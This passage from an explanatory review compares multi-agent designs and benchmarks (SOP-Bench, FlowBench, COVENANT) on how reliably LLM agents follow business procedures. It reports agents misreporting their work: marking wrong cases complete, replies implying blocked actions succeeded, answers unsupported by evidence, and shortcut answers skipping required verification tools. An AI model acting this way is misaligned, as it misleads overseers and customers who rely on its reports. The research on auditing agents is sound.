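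- **Debugging:** agents had to fix eight bugs in a signal-processing library until it passed a set of tests.
- **Library extension:** agents had to extend two parts of a text-processing library and write six new ones, which hidden tests then checked.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared MetaGPT with four other teams, all with five agents. In their design, LATTE, a lead agent drafts a graph of subtasks and four workers carry them out. Workers can add subtasks they discover along the way and claim any whose prerequisites are finished. The lead can reassign stuck work or order an extra check. The team can therefore revise its plan during the run, unlike a system that searches for a good workflow beforehand and then runs it unchanged. The second team used a frozen-plan version of LATTE, in which the lead writes a full plan at the start and nobody can change it. The third had a leader directing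 workers by message, and the fourth had five equal agents with no leader.

Each team attempted each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2, which made 300 runs in all. The token and time figures below are averages over successful runs:

| Team | Data analysis | Debugging | Library extension | Overall | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 96% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
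| Equal agents | 93% | 100% | 27% | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 94% | 90% | 23% | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Frozen plan | 88% | 44% | 40% | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 75% | 32% | 6% | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

MetaGPT came last on every task. The debugging task shows why its division of labour can be a handicap. The library already existed and had bugs, but the pipeline still began with a product manager writing requirements and a competitive analysis. An architect then designed the software before anyone had run the tests. Each role works from the previous role's document, and nobody can revise the plan when the engineer discovers what is wrong.

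Hong and colleagues recognized this limit in 2023, writing that real teams often don't hard-code how they interact and that a software company may change its procedure as it goes. It can do so because most of its steps, unlike the staff approval in the refund example, matter only for producing a working program.

MetaGPT's 34 percent is still weak evidence against fixed procedures in general. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the original code, written between April and August 2023, because it follows the published procedure faithfully. That code puts files where the architect's design specifies, which may not be where the task requires them. The hidden tests could then fail a working program, which may account for part of the 6 percent on library extension. The newer teams could also read the existing files directly.

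The frozen plan is a better test, since it ran on the same current software as LATTE. On library extension, where the required functions were known from the start, it matched LATTE's 40 percent but took more tokens and time. On debugging, it reached 44 percent and LATTE reached 100. The debugging task had eight bugs, some fixes could be checked only after others were in place, and agents learned what remained to be done by running the tests. The lead agent with the frozen plan had to list about eight subtasks at the start, on average, while LATTE's lead began with about four and the team added more as it found what was missing.

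Even this comparison changes more than one thing. Freezing the plan also stopped the lead from reassigning stuck work or ordering extra checks, and it switched off the automatic creation of repair tasks when tests failed. A fixed workflow could keep some of those abilities. StateFlow's state machines, for example, include an Error state. Some of the loss on debugging therefore comes from the team having no way to recover, and a better-designed fixed procedure might have lost less.

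The five equal agents, which had no set structure, scored 74 percent overall. That was not much below LATTE, and the gap could be chance (p = 0.16). But they used nearly three times as many tokens and overwrote each other's work about 35 times per run, compared with about four times in LATTE. For these tasks, explicit coordination helped mainly by reducing wasted work.

Every system in this comparison was a team. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that planning may add more overhead than it saves on short or simple tasks, where one agent would be enough. They did not test a single agent on these three tasks with the same models and test results. Hong and colleagues had not properly compared a team with a single agent either, because the lone engineer in their table was one role taken out of a pipeline, not an agent built to work alone.

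## How well do agents follow a procedure they are only told to follow?

Several research groups have measured how well agents follow a procedure when builders simply paste it into the instructions, and the results depend heavily on the procedure. On thirteen business procedures that Amazon assembled, the best combination of model and agent design got the right result 72 percent of the time on average, with scores ranging from 27 to 100 percent across procedures. These figures count correct final results, which an agent can reach even after skipping or misreading part of the procedure.

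### Text, code or flowchart

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FlowBench*, tested whether the format of a procedure matters. They collected 51 scenarios, such as searching for an apartment, and wrote a procedure for each from how-to sites, automation websites and search results. Human annotators checked the procedures for errors and gaps. GPT-4 then rewrote each one as Python-style pseudocode, which looks like a program but isn't meant to run, and as a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams.

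GPT-4 played the customer, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the agent had met all of the customer's goals. GPT-4o succeeded in 35.1 percent of conversations when it had a list of tools but no procedure. It reached 41.7 percent with the procedure written as text, 43.2 percent as code and 42.7 percent as a flowchart. The benchmark has 536 conversations, too few for gaps of one or two points between formats to mean much. Format mattered more for the older GPT-3.5, which rose from 29.8 percent to 37.0 percent with text but only to 31.3 percent with code.

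Surprisingly, having a procedure raised GPT-4o's score by only about seven points. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model can handle many of the scenarios with common sense, and they found that procedures helped more in specialised work such as automating office software. Part of the score therefore reflects what the model already knew about tasks such as renting a flat.

Many of the failed conversations came close to succeeding. With the text procedure, GPT-4o met 83 percent of the customers' goals on average, but it met every goal in only half that percentage of conversations.

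### Thirteen business procedures

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SOP-Bench*, tested agents on longer and more specialised procedures, including patient registration, aircraft inspection and fraud detection. (SOPBench, without the hyphen, is a separate benchmark from 2025.) People with experience of each field drafted the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then did most of the remaining construction:

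1. It listed the data fields that the procedure uses and the values each may take.
2. It revised the procedure to agree with that list.
3. It generated test cases, with the right final answer and the output of every tool call.
4. It wrote the tools, as code that returns the stored outputs.

The experts reviewed the output of each step and ran the code. With the model's help, they also made some of the material harder by adding vague instructions, irrelevant data and near-duplicate tools. This produced 2,411 cases, each with a known answer.

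Nandi and colleagues gave the full procedure to two simple agents. The function-calling agent uses the model's built-in tool calls in a loop of up to ten rounds. The ReAct agent has up to fifteen rounds and must use at least one tool before it answers. When Amazon first released the benchmark in June 2025, the function-calling agent averaged 27 percent and ReAct 48 percent. The latest averages are much higher:

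| Model | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.8% | 62.3% |
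| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4% | not tested |

Better models may not explain all of the rise since 2025, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet now averages about 65 percent. The tasks or the agent programs may also have changed.

Nandi and colleagues stress that newer models did not always do better, citing Claude Opus 4 at 72.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 63.3. Those models come from different lines, Anthropic's largest and its middle one, but under ReAct scores also fell within each line between versions 4 and 4.5, from 68.7 to 63.3 percent for Sonnet and from 72.4 to 68.3 for Opus. With function calling, scores in both lines barely changed. The loss therefore seems to come from how the newer models work with this ReAct program, which finds each action by searching the model's reply for fixed labels. A model that words its replies differently could lose points for format even if it chose the right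 actions.

The longer preprint, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), reports the scores by procedure and model. The last column of the table below gives the best score any model reached with either agent.

| Procedure | Tools | Length in tokens | Opus 4, function calling | Opus 4, ReAct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 753 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting sellers' emails | 4 | 766 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
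| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 834 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Referral fraud, simple | 3 | 1,502 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Referral fraud, complex | 6 | 2,576 | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Video classification | 25 | 1,249 | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 775 | 73% | 83% | 87% |
| Traffic spoofing | 6 | 854 | 79% | 60% | 86% |
| Customer service | 10 | 1,457 | 56% | 56% | 79% |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 653 | 56% | 65% | 69% |
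| Content flagging | 4 | 850 | 36% | 27% | 60% |
| Video annotation | 26 | 4,492 | 37% | 38% | 58% |
| Business verification | 8 | 1,359 | 43% | 31% | 58% |

In aircraft inspection, scores depended heavily on the harness. With the same text and tools, Opus 4 scored 45 percent with the function-calling agent and 97 percent with the other agent. Opus 4.5 scored 23 and 97 percent. A company that tested only the function-calling agent would have concluded that these models couldn't do the task.

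The number of branches does not predict which procedures are hard. The average score across models and agents was 84 percent on the complex fraud procedure, which has 28 steps and 12 decision points, but 28 percent on video annotation, which has eight steps and two decision points. Video annotation also has the longest text and the most tools, and Nandi and colleagues decline to say which of these causes the low score. The two fraud procedures allow a cleaner comparison. Opus 4 was about as accurate on the complex version as on the simple one, but it took 51 percent longer with function calling and 34 percent longer with ReAct.

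People also misjudge what agents will find difficult. Three experts rated the complex fraud procedure 8.7 out of 10 for difficulty and warehouse inspection 4.7, but agents did far better on the fraud cases. However, a faulty tool caused some of the warehouse failures.

*SOP-Maze* (2025) tests whether a model can read a procedure and apply it to a case, using 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios. The model receives a procedure and a user's input, and answers in a prescribed format that a program can grade. As Nandi and colleagues point out, the tasks involve no tool calls, so a model that understands procedures would score well even if it were bad at carrying them out with tools.

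### Results with models from 2026

The newest models in Amazon's tables date from 2025. Kang and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT 5.4, as the baseline in their test of a verifier. Given only the policy text, it succeeded in single attempts on 64 percent of airline tasks, 80 percent of shop tasks and 38 percent of telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench. The figures for succeeding four times out of four, given earlier, were lower.

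Kang and colleagues also separate the tasks in which the agent should refuse a request from those in which it should carry one out:

| Tasks | Should refuse | Should carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 87% | 43% |
| Shop | 93% | 79% |
| Telephone support | 72% | 18% |

An agent can often refuse a request correctly after doing little of the procedure, but carrying out a permitted request usually requires it to complete every step up to the change itself. A company that tests its agent mostly on requests it should refuse will therefore overestimate how well the agent follows the procedure. A good test of the refund agent from the first section would include many customers who are owed refunds.

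Wizwand's *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, a page that collects results, lists agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 at between 85 and 100 percent in April 2026, and agents running MiniMax M2.7 at 90 and 95. These would be large gains over the scores in the table above. But every score is a multiple of five, which is what a sample of 20 cases would produce, and 20 cases could not cover thirteen procedures well. If the sample was that small, the gap between 85 and 100 percent is three cases. The scores are a reason to expect better results from newer models, but they don't establish how much better.

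Kang and colleagues also mention JourneyBench, a 2026 customer-service benchmark for dynamic prompting, in which the agent's instructions change during the conversation. This approach is therefore closer to designs that release one step at a time than to pasting the procedure into the prompt as plain text.

### Five ways to depart from a procedure

A single success rate combines several kinds of mistake that need different remedies. The shop's refund procedure, with its limits of 30 days and 200 dollars, can illustrate these mistakes.

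| Failure | What the agent does | Does the final result reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Refunds the 340-dollar headphones without asking staff | No, because the shop did owe her the money |
| Wrong tool | Issues store credit instead of a refund | Yes |
| Wrong branch | Establishes that an order is 45 days old, then pays anyway | Yes |
| Invented step | Demands a photograph of the broken headphones first | No, unless the customer gives up |
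| Misread condition | Takes the approval limit to be 300 dollars | Only for orders between 200 and 300 dollars |

An agent can have the rule and the facts right and still take the wrong branch. It can also misread a condition and consistently apply the wrong rule. Misread conditions are harder to find by sampling, because most orders come out the same under the correct reading and the mistaken one, so testers have to pick cases close to each limit.

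FlowBench gives a rough idea of how often agents omit or add steps, because Xiao and colleagues compared the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Without a procedure, GPT-4o missed about 30 percent of the expected calls, and about 32 percent of the calls it made matched nothing on the list. The text procedure reduced these figures to 19 and 26 percent, so it helped more with omissions than with additions. Some errors count as both, however, because a call matched only if the tool and all its required inputs were right. Looking up the wrong order number, for example, would count as both a missing call and an extra one.

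Irrelevant tools make it harder for an agent to choose the right one. The video annotation task comes with 26 tools but requires only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the ReAct agent rose from 20.8 to 37 percent. Any builder can easily make the same change. The agent still failed on most cases, so irrelevant tools were only part of the problem.

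Vague conditions probably explain much of the trouble agents have with content flagging. The procedure is short and has only four tools, so neither its length nor the number of tools is likely to confuse an agent. But the experts deliberately left some thresholds for the agent to interpret, and the best score was 60 percent. Real procedures have the same kind of gap. Nandi and colleagues reproduce part of a patient registration form from the University of North Texas Health Science Center, in which steps 4 and 6 both tell staff to verify the patient's insurance. The form doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do so twice, so an agent has to guess what an experienced clerk would know.

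### Why correct answers hide mistakes

SOP-Bench grades only the final output. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge this and invite others to add measures of the intermediate steps. FlowBench checks tool calls, but it credits an expected call wherever it occurs in the conversation. If the refund agent paid first and requested approval afterwards, both calls would still count as correct.

A small calculation shows how far a score could overstate adherence. Suppose that an agent carries out the procedure correctly in a share *a* of its runs, and that a faulty run still ends in the right answer with probability *g*. The score will then be

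*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g*

The simple fraud procedure has three possible outcomes: close the account, do nothing, or declare the case inconclusive. If a faulty run picks among them at random, it will be right a third of the time, so *g* is one third. A score of 60 percent would then mean that 40 percent of the runs were sound, and a score of 98 percent would mean that 97 percent were. On this assumption, a high score is a fairly good estimate of the share of sound runs, but a middling score is well above it.

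Assuming that an agent guesses randomly when it skips a step often overestimates how reliably it follows the procedure. If the refund agent never checks the age of an order, it will still be right about every order under 30 days old, which may be nearly all of them. If so, *g* is close to 1 for that step, and even a very high score is weak evidence that the agent performed the check. Most of the successful telephone-support runs in Kang and colleagues' study fit this pattern, because they had skipped or misordered a required step.

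The preprint's timings are another reason for suspicion. Nandi and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 tied for the best score on content flagging, with an average run of 3.7 seconds. Opus 4 under the same ReAct agent took 138 seconds and scored 27 percent. R1 reasons at length, so 3.7 seconds is very little time for it to call four tools in sequence. It may have skipped some of them, but the published scores can't show whether it did because they don't count calls.

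Agents also rarely report that something has gone wrong. Opus 4 marked at least 99 percent of its cases as complete on all thirteen procedures, including those where most of its answers were wrong. A company can't rely on the status an agent gives a case to decide whether a person should review it.

### What stored answers and tidied procedures leave untested

Every tool in SOP-Bench looks up a stored output. This makes the tests repeatable but leaves out most of the failures of real software, such as payment timeouts and outdated addresses. An agent that repeats a call gets the same reply and does no harm, so one with a good score might still make double payments in a real system.

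The procedures are also tidier than the ones companies use. Nandi and colleagues give the example of an instruction to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology". After the model had listed the data fields, the revised instruction gave never, former and current as the permitted values. This change was sensible because the case would otherwise have no single right answer. But it also removed some of the difficulty of real work, and a few deliberately vague thresholds restore only part of it.

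In the customer service procedure, the agent gets an account number and a description of the fault, and works from stored data. It never talks to a customer, so it doesn't have to handle one who changes her mind, gives the wrong account number or insists that a colleague has already approved the request. FlowBench and τ²-bench do include simulated customers, and Xiao and colleagues gave some of theirs small talk and irrelevant requests, but these customers are still language models working from a script.

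The answer key can also be wrong, or reflect only one of two reasonable readings of the procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the test cases, and on content flagging it scored 60 percent with ReAct and 57 percent with function calling, while no later Claude model scored above 39 percent. It may interpret the vague thresholds the same way when taking the test as it did when writing the answers. That can't fully explain the results, since DeepSeek R1 also reached 60 percent, and on aircraft inspection Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest ReAct score of any model, at 13 percent. But where a rule is vague, some of the failures in these tables may be cases where the agent followed a reasonable reading of the procedure that differs from the one in the answer key.

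## What changes when software enforces the steps?

Agents skip fewer steps when software controls the order, but they don't always get more cases right. Schabert and Peters measured both effects over 15,475 runs of the business procedures in Amazon's SOP-Bench. Agents given a procedure one step at a time followed it more often than agents given the whole text, and they almost never reached a right answer without doing the steps. With one step at a time, the smallest model may have become slightly more accurate, but three larger ones became less accurate, and each run cost more than twice as much.

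### The same text, whole or one step at a time

Both versions of the experiment used the same wording for the procedures. Schabert and Peters had rewritten each procedure with keywords from internet standards, such as MUST and SHOULD, and had named the exact tool for each step. In one version, the model had the whole text in its standing instructions. In the other, it called a tool named `run_sop` to get each instruction and had to submit a written report on the previous step before receiving the next, so it couldn't read ahead.

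They tested four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the large DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which they class as a frontier model. Each model attempted each case once in each version. They dropped one procedure because it had a faulty tool, leaving 13, and excluded video annotation from the adherence figures because it branches too widely for their measure. Most of their results therefore cover 12 procedures, with about 1,880 runs per model in each version.

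A run counts as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools that its case called for. If N is the set of expected tools and C is the set the agent called, then

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

and the run passes at 0.5 or above. This is a low bar. The headphones refund needs four tools, for looking up the order, requesting approval, paying and writing to the customer. An agent that never requested approval but made the other three calls would have a coverage of 0.75 and count as adherent. The measure also ignores the order of the calls, their inputs and any extra calls. Schabert and Peters chose it because many cases allow several valid orders and some properly end early.

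Two more measures build on this one. Path consistency is the share of adherent runs of a procedure that used the most common sequence of tool calls. The grounded success rate is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct. A correct answer from a run below the threshold is ungrounded, meaning the agent took a shortcut.

### Fewer skipped steps and almost no shortcuts

In the table, "text" means the model had the whole procedure, and "steps" means the server released it one step at a time.

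| Model | Adherent runs, text | Adherent runs, steps | Shortcut answers, text | Shortcut answers, steps | Path consistency, text | Path consistency, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 53% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 65% | 78% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 70% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 74% | 79% |

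Adherence rose for every model, and most for the smallest. Even with the full text, shortcut answers were a small share of all runs, but they clustered in business verification, where an agent decides whether a company is what it claims to be. Depending on the model, 31 to 49 percent of correct answers there were shortcuts, and according to Schabert and Peters, those runs called none of the prescribed verification tools. Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models, used shortcuts for 34 of its 71 correct answers. With step-by-step delivery it used none, and only Ministral still used any (3 of 39).

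Path consistency improved less clearly, with statistically significant gains only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. In the dangerous goods procedure, which has no branches, GLM 5 used six different sequences of calls with the text and one with the steps, but Kimi K2.5 went from one sequence to four. Ministral followed the procedure far more often but no more uniformly, and the number of different sequences it used rose by about half. In customer service, which does branch, consistency stayed low for all the models, as it should, because different customers need different steps.

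### Why the larger models lost accuracy

Raw accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the sum of the grounded success rate and the shortcut answers. Adding the two for each model gives these figures:

| Model | Grounded, text | Grounded, steps | Raw, text | Raw, steps | Change in raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 67.8% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 79.2% | −2.5 |
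| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | 86.9% | 82.2% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 84.0% | −3.8 |

Ministral's grounded success rose by 6.5 points, which sounds like a substantial gain in accuracy. But its shortcut answers fell by 4.2 points over the same runs, so only 2.3 points are extra correct answers. That is about 43 more correct answers in 1,880, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 5.4, so it could be chance. The other 4.2 points are correct answers that used to be shortcuts and now have steps behind them. (These are net figures. Some of the cases that Ministral used to get right by a shortcut it now gets wrong, and others have taken their place.)

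The gain came mainly from procedures that Ministral had tended to abandon. In traffic spoofing, it both followed the procedure and got the answer right in 6 percent of cases when given the procedure as text, and in 64 percent when software enforced the steps. Schabert and Peters conclude that the small model could carry out each step but couldn't work out the whole sequence from a long document.

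The larger models could already do that, so they had less to gain, and they lost their shortcuts. In business verification, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of 90 cases correctly when it had the procedure as text, 36 of them by a shortcut. When software enforced the steps, it took no shortcuts and answered 35 correctly. Those 38 lost answers account for about 2 points of its 2.5-point loss across all 1,880 runs. A company that wants only the right verdict would prefer the text version, but one that must be able to prove it verified its business customers can't use the 36 shortcut answers.

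Lost shortcuts explain only 1.9 of GLM 5's 4.7 lost points and 2.1 of Kimi K2.5's 3.8. The rest is a fall in grounded success, meaning that some cases these models used to handle properly now came out wrong. The most likely reason is that a model that sees only one step at a time can't look ahead, which matters in procedures that branch. Kimi K2.5's fall in grounded success could be due to chance, though, and GLM 5's becomes a small gain if every procedure is weighted equally regardless of its number of cases.

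Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Kimi K2.5 went from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and from 37 to 81 seconds. The cost rises because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. Schabert and Peters expect that prompt caching, a discount on text the model has already processed, would remove much of the extra cost. They point out that Ministral with the steps costs 1.5 cents per grounded answer, while Kimi K2.5 with the steps costs about 3.5 times as much. But Kimi K2.5 does slightly better with the text than with the steps, at about 2.5 cents per grounded answer. Choosing Ministral with the steps over Kimi K2.5 with the text would save about a cent per grounded answer but lower the grounded success rate from 85.5 to 67.5 percent.

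### How much of the improvement follows from the design

A model that must report on each step before it gets the next will almost inevitably call more tools, and the adherence measure counts tools. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that shortcuts nearly disappeared partly because of this design. Step-by-step delivery also has less of an advantage under a stricter measure. When they required every expected tool instead of half, adherence was lower with the steps than with the text for GLM 5 (84 percent against 87) and Kimi K2.5 (83 against 89).

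It is hard to tell which version of the measure is fairer, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each case requires. Schabert and Peters tried to derive a list from correct runs, but a list drawn from runs with either the text or the steps made the other look worse by a similar margin. The fall in shortcuts held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the larger models it depended on the definition.

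The experiment also changes three things at once: the model sees a short instruction instead of a long document, it can't move on until it reports, and it gets extra advice at each step, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. Any of these could have raised adherence. Schabert and Peters suggest a test in which the model sees one step at a time but may ask for any other, which would separate the effect of short instructions from the effect of enforcement.

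### Showing, telling and blocking

A different experiment comes close to that separation. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated a user who directs an agent through a procurement project. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and sometimes mentions a finished step again without ordering a repeat. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should, exactly once, and nothing else. They kept the model and the episodes the same and varied how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on ten-step projects:

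| What the agent gets | Success, no reasoning before replies | Success, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% | 80% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "execute now" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and software that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

The checklist was always right, yet without reasoning the agent still failed in almost half of the episodes. In one, it wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then carried the step out again. The biggest improvement came when software worked out what the record implied and gave the agent the answer. The further gain from refusing wrong actions is less certain. Some agents declined to repeat a step but quoted its completion code, which the main scoring counted as a repeat. When Zhang and colleagues scored such replies as refusals,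 the gap between the last two rows was no longer significant for this model. With reasoning on, the gap was not significant even under the main scoring.

Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026), in *COVENANT*, found much the same with a system that turns written instructions into a graph and has a controller walk through it. The controller gives the agent one step at a time, checks the proposed action and asks for a correction if the check fails. They ran 120 cases from three benchmarks on five agent programs and five models, with and without the controller. Success rose in all 25 combinations, and from 43.2 to 73.1 percent overall, although results on airline bookings were slightly worse.

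Wang and colleagues also tested the parts separately on 85 of the cases. The agent alone succeeded 40 percent of the time. Software that removed unavailable actions but let the agent choose among the rest raised this only to 42.4 percent. A controller that chose the next step reached 70.6 percent, and adding checks with corrections raised this to 74.1 percent. The variants came from two versions of the program, so the small differences mean little, but the controller's 28-point gain is too large to dismiss. Like Zhang and colleagues, they got most of the benefit from software that chose the next step.

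The larger models in Schabert and Peters's experiment may have gained nothing in accuracy because the server releases the steps in written order and leaves the model to work out which branch applies, while Wang and colleagues' controller keeps track of the branches. These models also had less room to improve, since they already got more than 80 percent of cases right from the text.

When a model follows the text almost perfectly, enforcement has little left to fix. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* describes a test on a library assistant with five tools, which must check that nobody has recalled a book before renewing the loan. Each version of the assistant ran 600 times:

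| Version | Runs passed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary of the rules | 82.5% | 2,329 |
| Full written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 |
| Checks before tool calls and on replies | 100% | 3,346 |
| Fixed graph of steps | 80.8% | 3,116 |

The full procedure failed in about one of the 600 runs. The fixed graph did badly mainly because it had no path for one of the six test scenarios, in which a customer only asked which books she had borrowed. It passed 96.6 percent of runs on the other five. The test covers one small task, and Strands Agents is promoting the checks as a feature of its own toolkit. Still, the token counts, like StateFlow's costs, show that enforcement can be inexpensive when it shortens the instructions. Schabert and Peters's server, by contrast, added turns to the conversation.

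Software can also enforce steps based on a wrong judgement. Zhang and colleagues used a model to match each request to a step in the project. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was wrong in just over 2 percent of turns, and success with refusals fell from 100 to 78 percent of episodes. An agent that had only the conversation did no worse after the rewording.

### A harness that made the plans match

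Schabert and Peters compared the names and order of tool calls. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) compared everything the agent produced, and at first a state machine seemed to make agents less predictable. Dhage used two invented tasks. In one, the agent calculates expected losses on 12 loans, four of which have invalid data, and in the other it sorts ten contract clauses into types. Both tasks have four steps in a fixed order: load, validate, calculate or classify, and report.

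The harness moved the agent through a fixed sequence of states, forced it to use the one permitted tool in each state, validated every result, and retried a failed step a limited number of times. Dhage ran each task 100 times per condition with two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. The reproducibility rate is the share of runs whose full record matches the most common record exactly. The last column shows results with an added check on the agent's plan before it starts work.

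| Task | Model | No harness | State machine | State machine and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loan losses | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The state machine significantly raised reproducibility in one of the four combinations and significantly lowered it in two. Dhage traced this to the plan that the agent wrote before starting. The tool calls, states and final output were the same in nearly every successful run, with or without the harness. But the plan's wording varied between runs, and a difference as small as "Load Document" versus "load_document" prevented an exact match. The rises and falls in the fourth column reflect which phrasing happened to be common in a batch of 100 runs.

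The plan check requires the agent to write its plan as a list of states and tools in a set format. If the list doesn't match the state machine, the agent must try again, and no tool runs until it does match. Three combinations then reached a perfect score and the fourth reached 0.980, because in two runs the model failed to call its tool. (Dhage's abstract gives a perfect score for all four.)

Almost all of this gain comes from how the harness keeps its records. Once a plan passes the check, the harness logs the standard list of states and tools in place of the model's own words, so the logged plans can no longer differ. The check could hardly have changed what the agent did, since the state machine already fixed the order and allowed one tool per state. Dhage doesn't rescore the earlier runs without the plans. As a rough estimate, if successful runs differed only in their plans, the reproducibility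 rate without plans would have about equaled the task success rate, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in every combination before the plan check. Better execution would then account for at most about three percentage points of Gemma's rise from 0.42 to 1.00 on loan losses.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether a state machine makes an agent's actions more predictable, because on these short tasks the actions barely varied even without one. Actions might vary more on a longer task, giving a state machine more to correct. Dhage cites a 2026 study by Yagubyan of six models on 19 tasks, in which repeated runs kept a similar order of tool calls (an average similarity of 0.87) but varied more in the inputs they gave the tools (0.69). If that pattern is general, a harness that controls only the order of calls does not control their inputs, which are less stable.

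The agent used 15 to 17 percent fewer tokens with the full harness than without a harness. Qwen finished 14 to 25 percent faster with it, but Gemma took 41 to 47 percent longer, perhaps because Gemma had to rewrite its plan more often, though Dhage didn't count the rewrites.

### What an auditor can check in a step log

The records of a step-by-step system are of two kinds, and they deserve different amounts of trust. The harness can record each tool call, with its inputs, its result and the time. The model can also write a report on each step, as it did for Schabert and Peters's server. An auditor looking at the headphones refund could use them as follows:

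| Question | Evidence in the log | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent find the order? | The lookup and the database's reply | Yes |
| Did staff approve the refund before the payment? | The approval and the payment, with times | Yes, if both entries have the same order and sum |
| Did the agent check that the order was under 30 days old? | The model's own report | No |
| Did staff get a fair account of the case? | The text of the approval request | Only if someone compares it with the customer's message |
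| Did the agent rely on what it found? | None | No |

If code, rather than the model, compares the dates, the third answer becomes yes. So how useful a log is depends on which steps the builder has moved from the model into code.

A model's report can be wrong without anything contradicting it. The public package *sop-mcp* releases procedures much as Schabert and Peters's server does. According to its documentation, version 0.6.0 accepts the model's report on each step but doesn't store or process it. The report is meant to make the model write down specific results, such as a registration number, in its own conversation. The server also doesn't track the agent's progress, and relies on the agent to state which step it has finished. A model that reported step 5 straight after step 2 would presumably receive step 6. Schabert and Peters may have used a different version, and they computed their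 adherence figures from the recorded tool calls, not from the model's reports.

The adherence measure ignores the order and inputs of those recorded calls, but an auditor could check them and would find the payment that came before its approval. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) builds this kind of check into an automatic test. In its central example, a refund-like case, an agent uses the right tool on the right charge for the right amount, and the call succeeds, but the agent never established the facts that would justify it. The test keeps a ledger of the evidence each action requires and replays every run to check whether the agent had obtained that evidence, about the right customer or charge, before it acted.

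Even a complete ledger can't establish that the agent used the evidence. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates this question from whether the task succeeded and whether the claimed result occurred. *EVIDENT* (2026) measures how often agents that operate graphical interfaces give answers that the evidence they saw doesn't support. On tasks that require an inference from context, 37 percent of a Claude model's runs ended in an apparently successful answer even though the agent never saw the evidence for it. A log of what appeared on the screen would expose those runs. In 31 percent of a Gemini model's runs on the same kind of task, the agent saw the evidence but gave an answer that went beyond it. The log would contain every required step in these runs, so an auditor could catch them only by comparing the answer with the evidence.

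An agent's messages to its user are an even less reliable record. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the software blocked 86 wrong actions by the smaller of their Qwen models, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply implied that the work had gone through. When the software reported each blocked action to the agent in the same turn, none of 89 replies implied this.

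## What do teams running agents in production report?

Most teams that run agents for real users fix the main steps in advance, keep runs short and have people check the results. This is the main finding of *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The teams said they accepted less capable agents in exchange for control because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable. Companies that sell models give similar advice about predictable tasks, although in March 2026 Anthropic advised developers to try a single agent before building a workflow.

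Of the 20 interviewed teams, 14 had systems in full production and six were in final pilots. In the survey, 86 answers concerned systems in production or pilot. Practitioners could skip any question, so the main figures rest on fewer answers than that:

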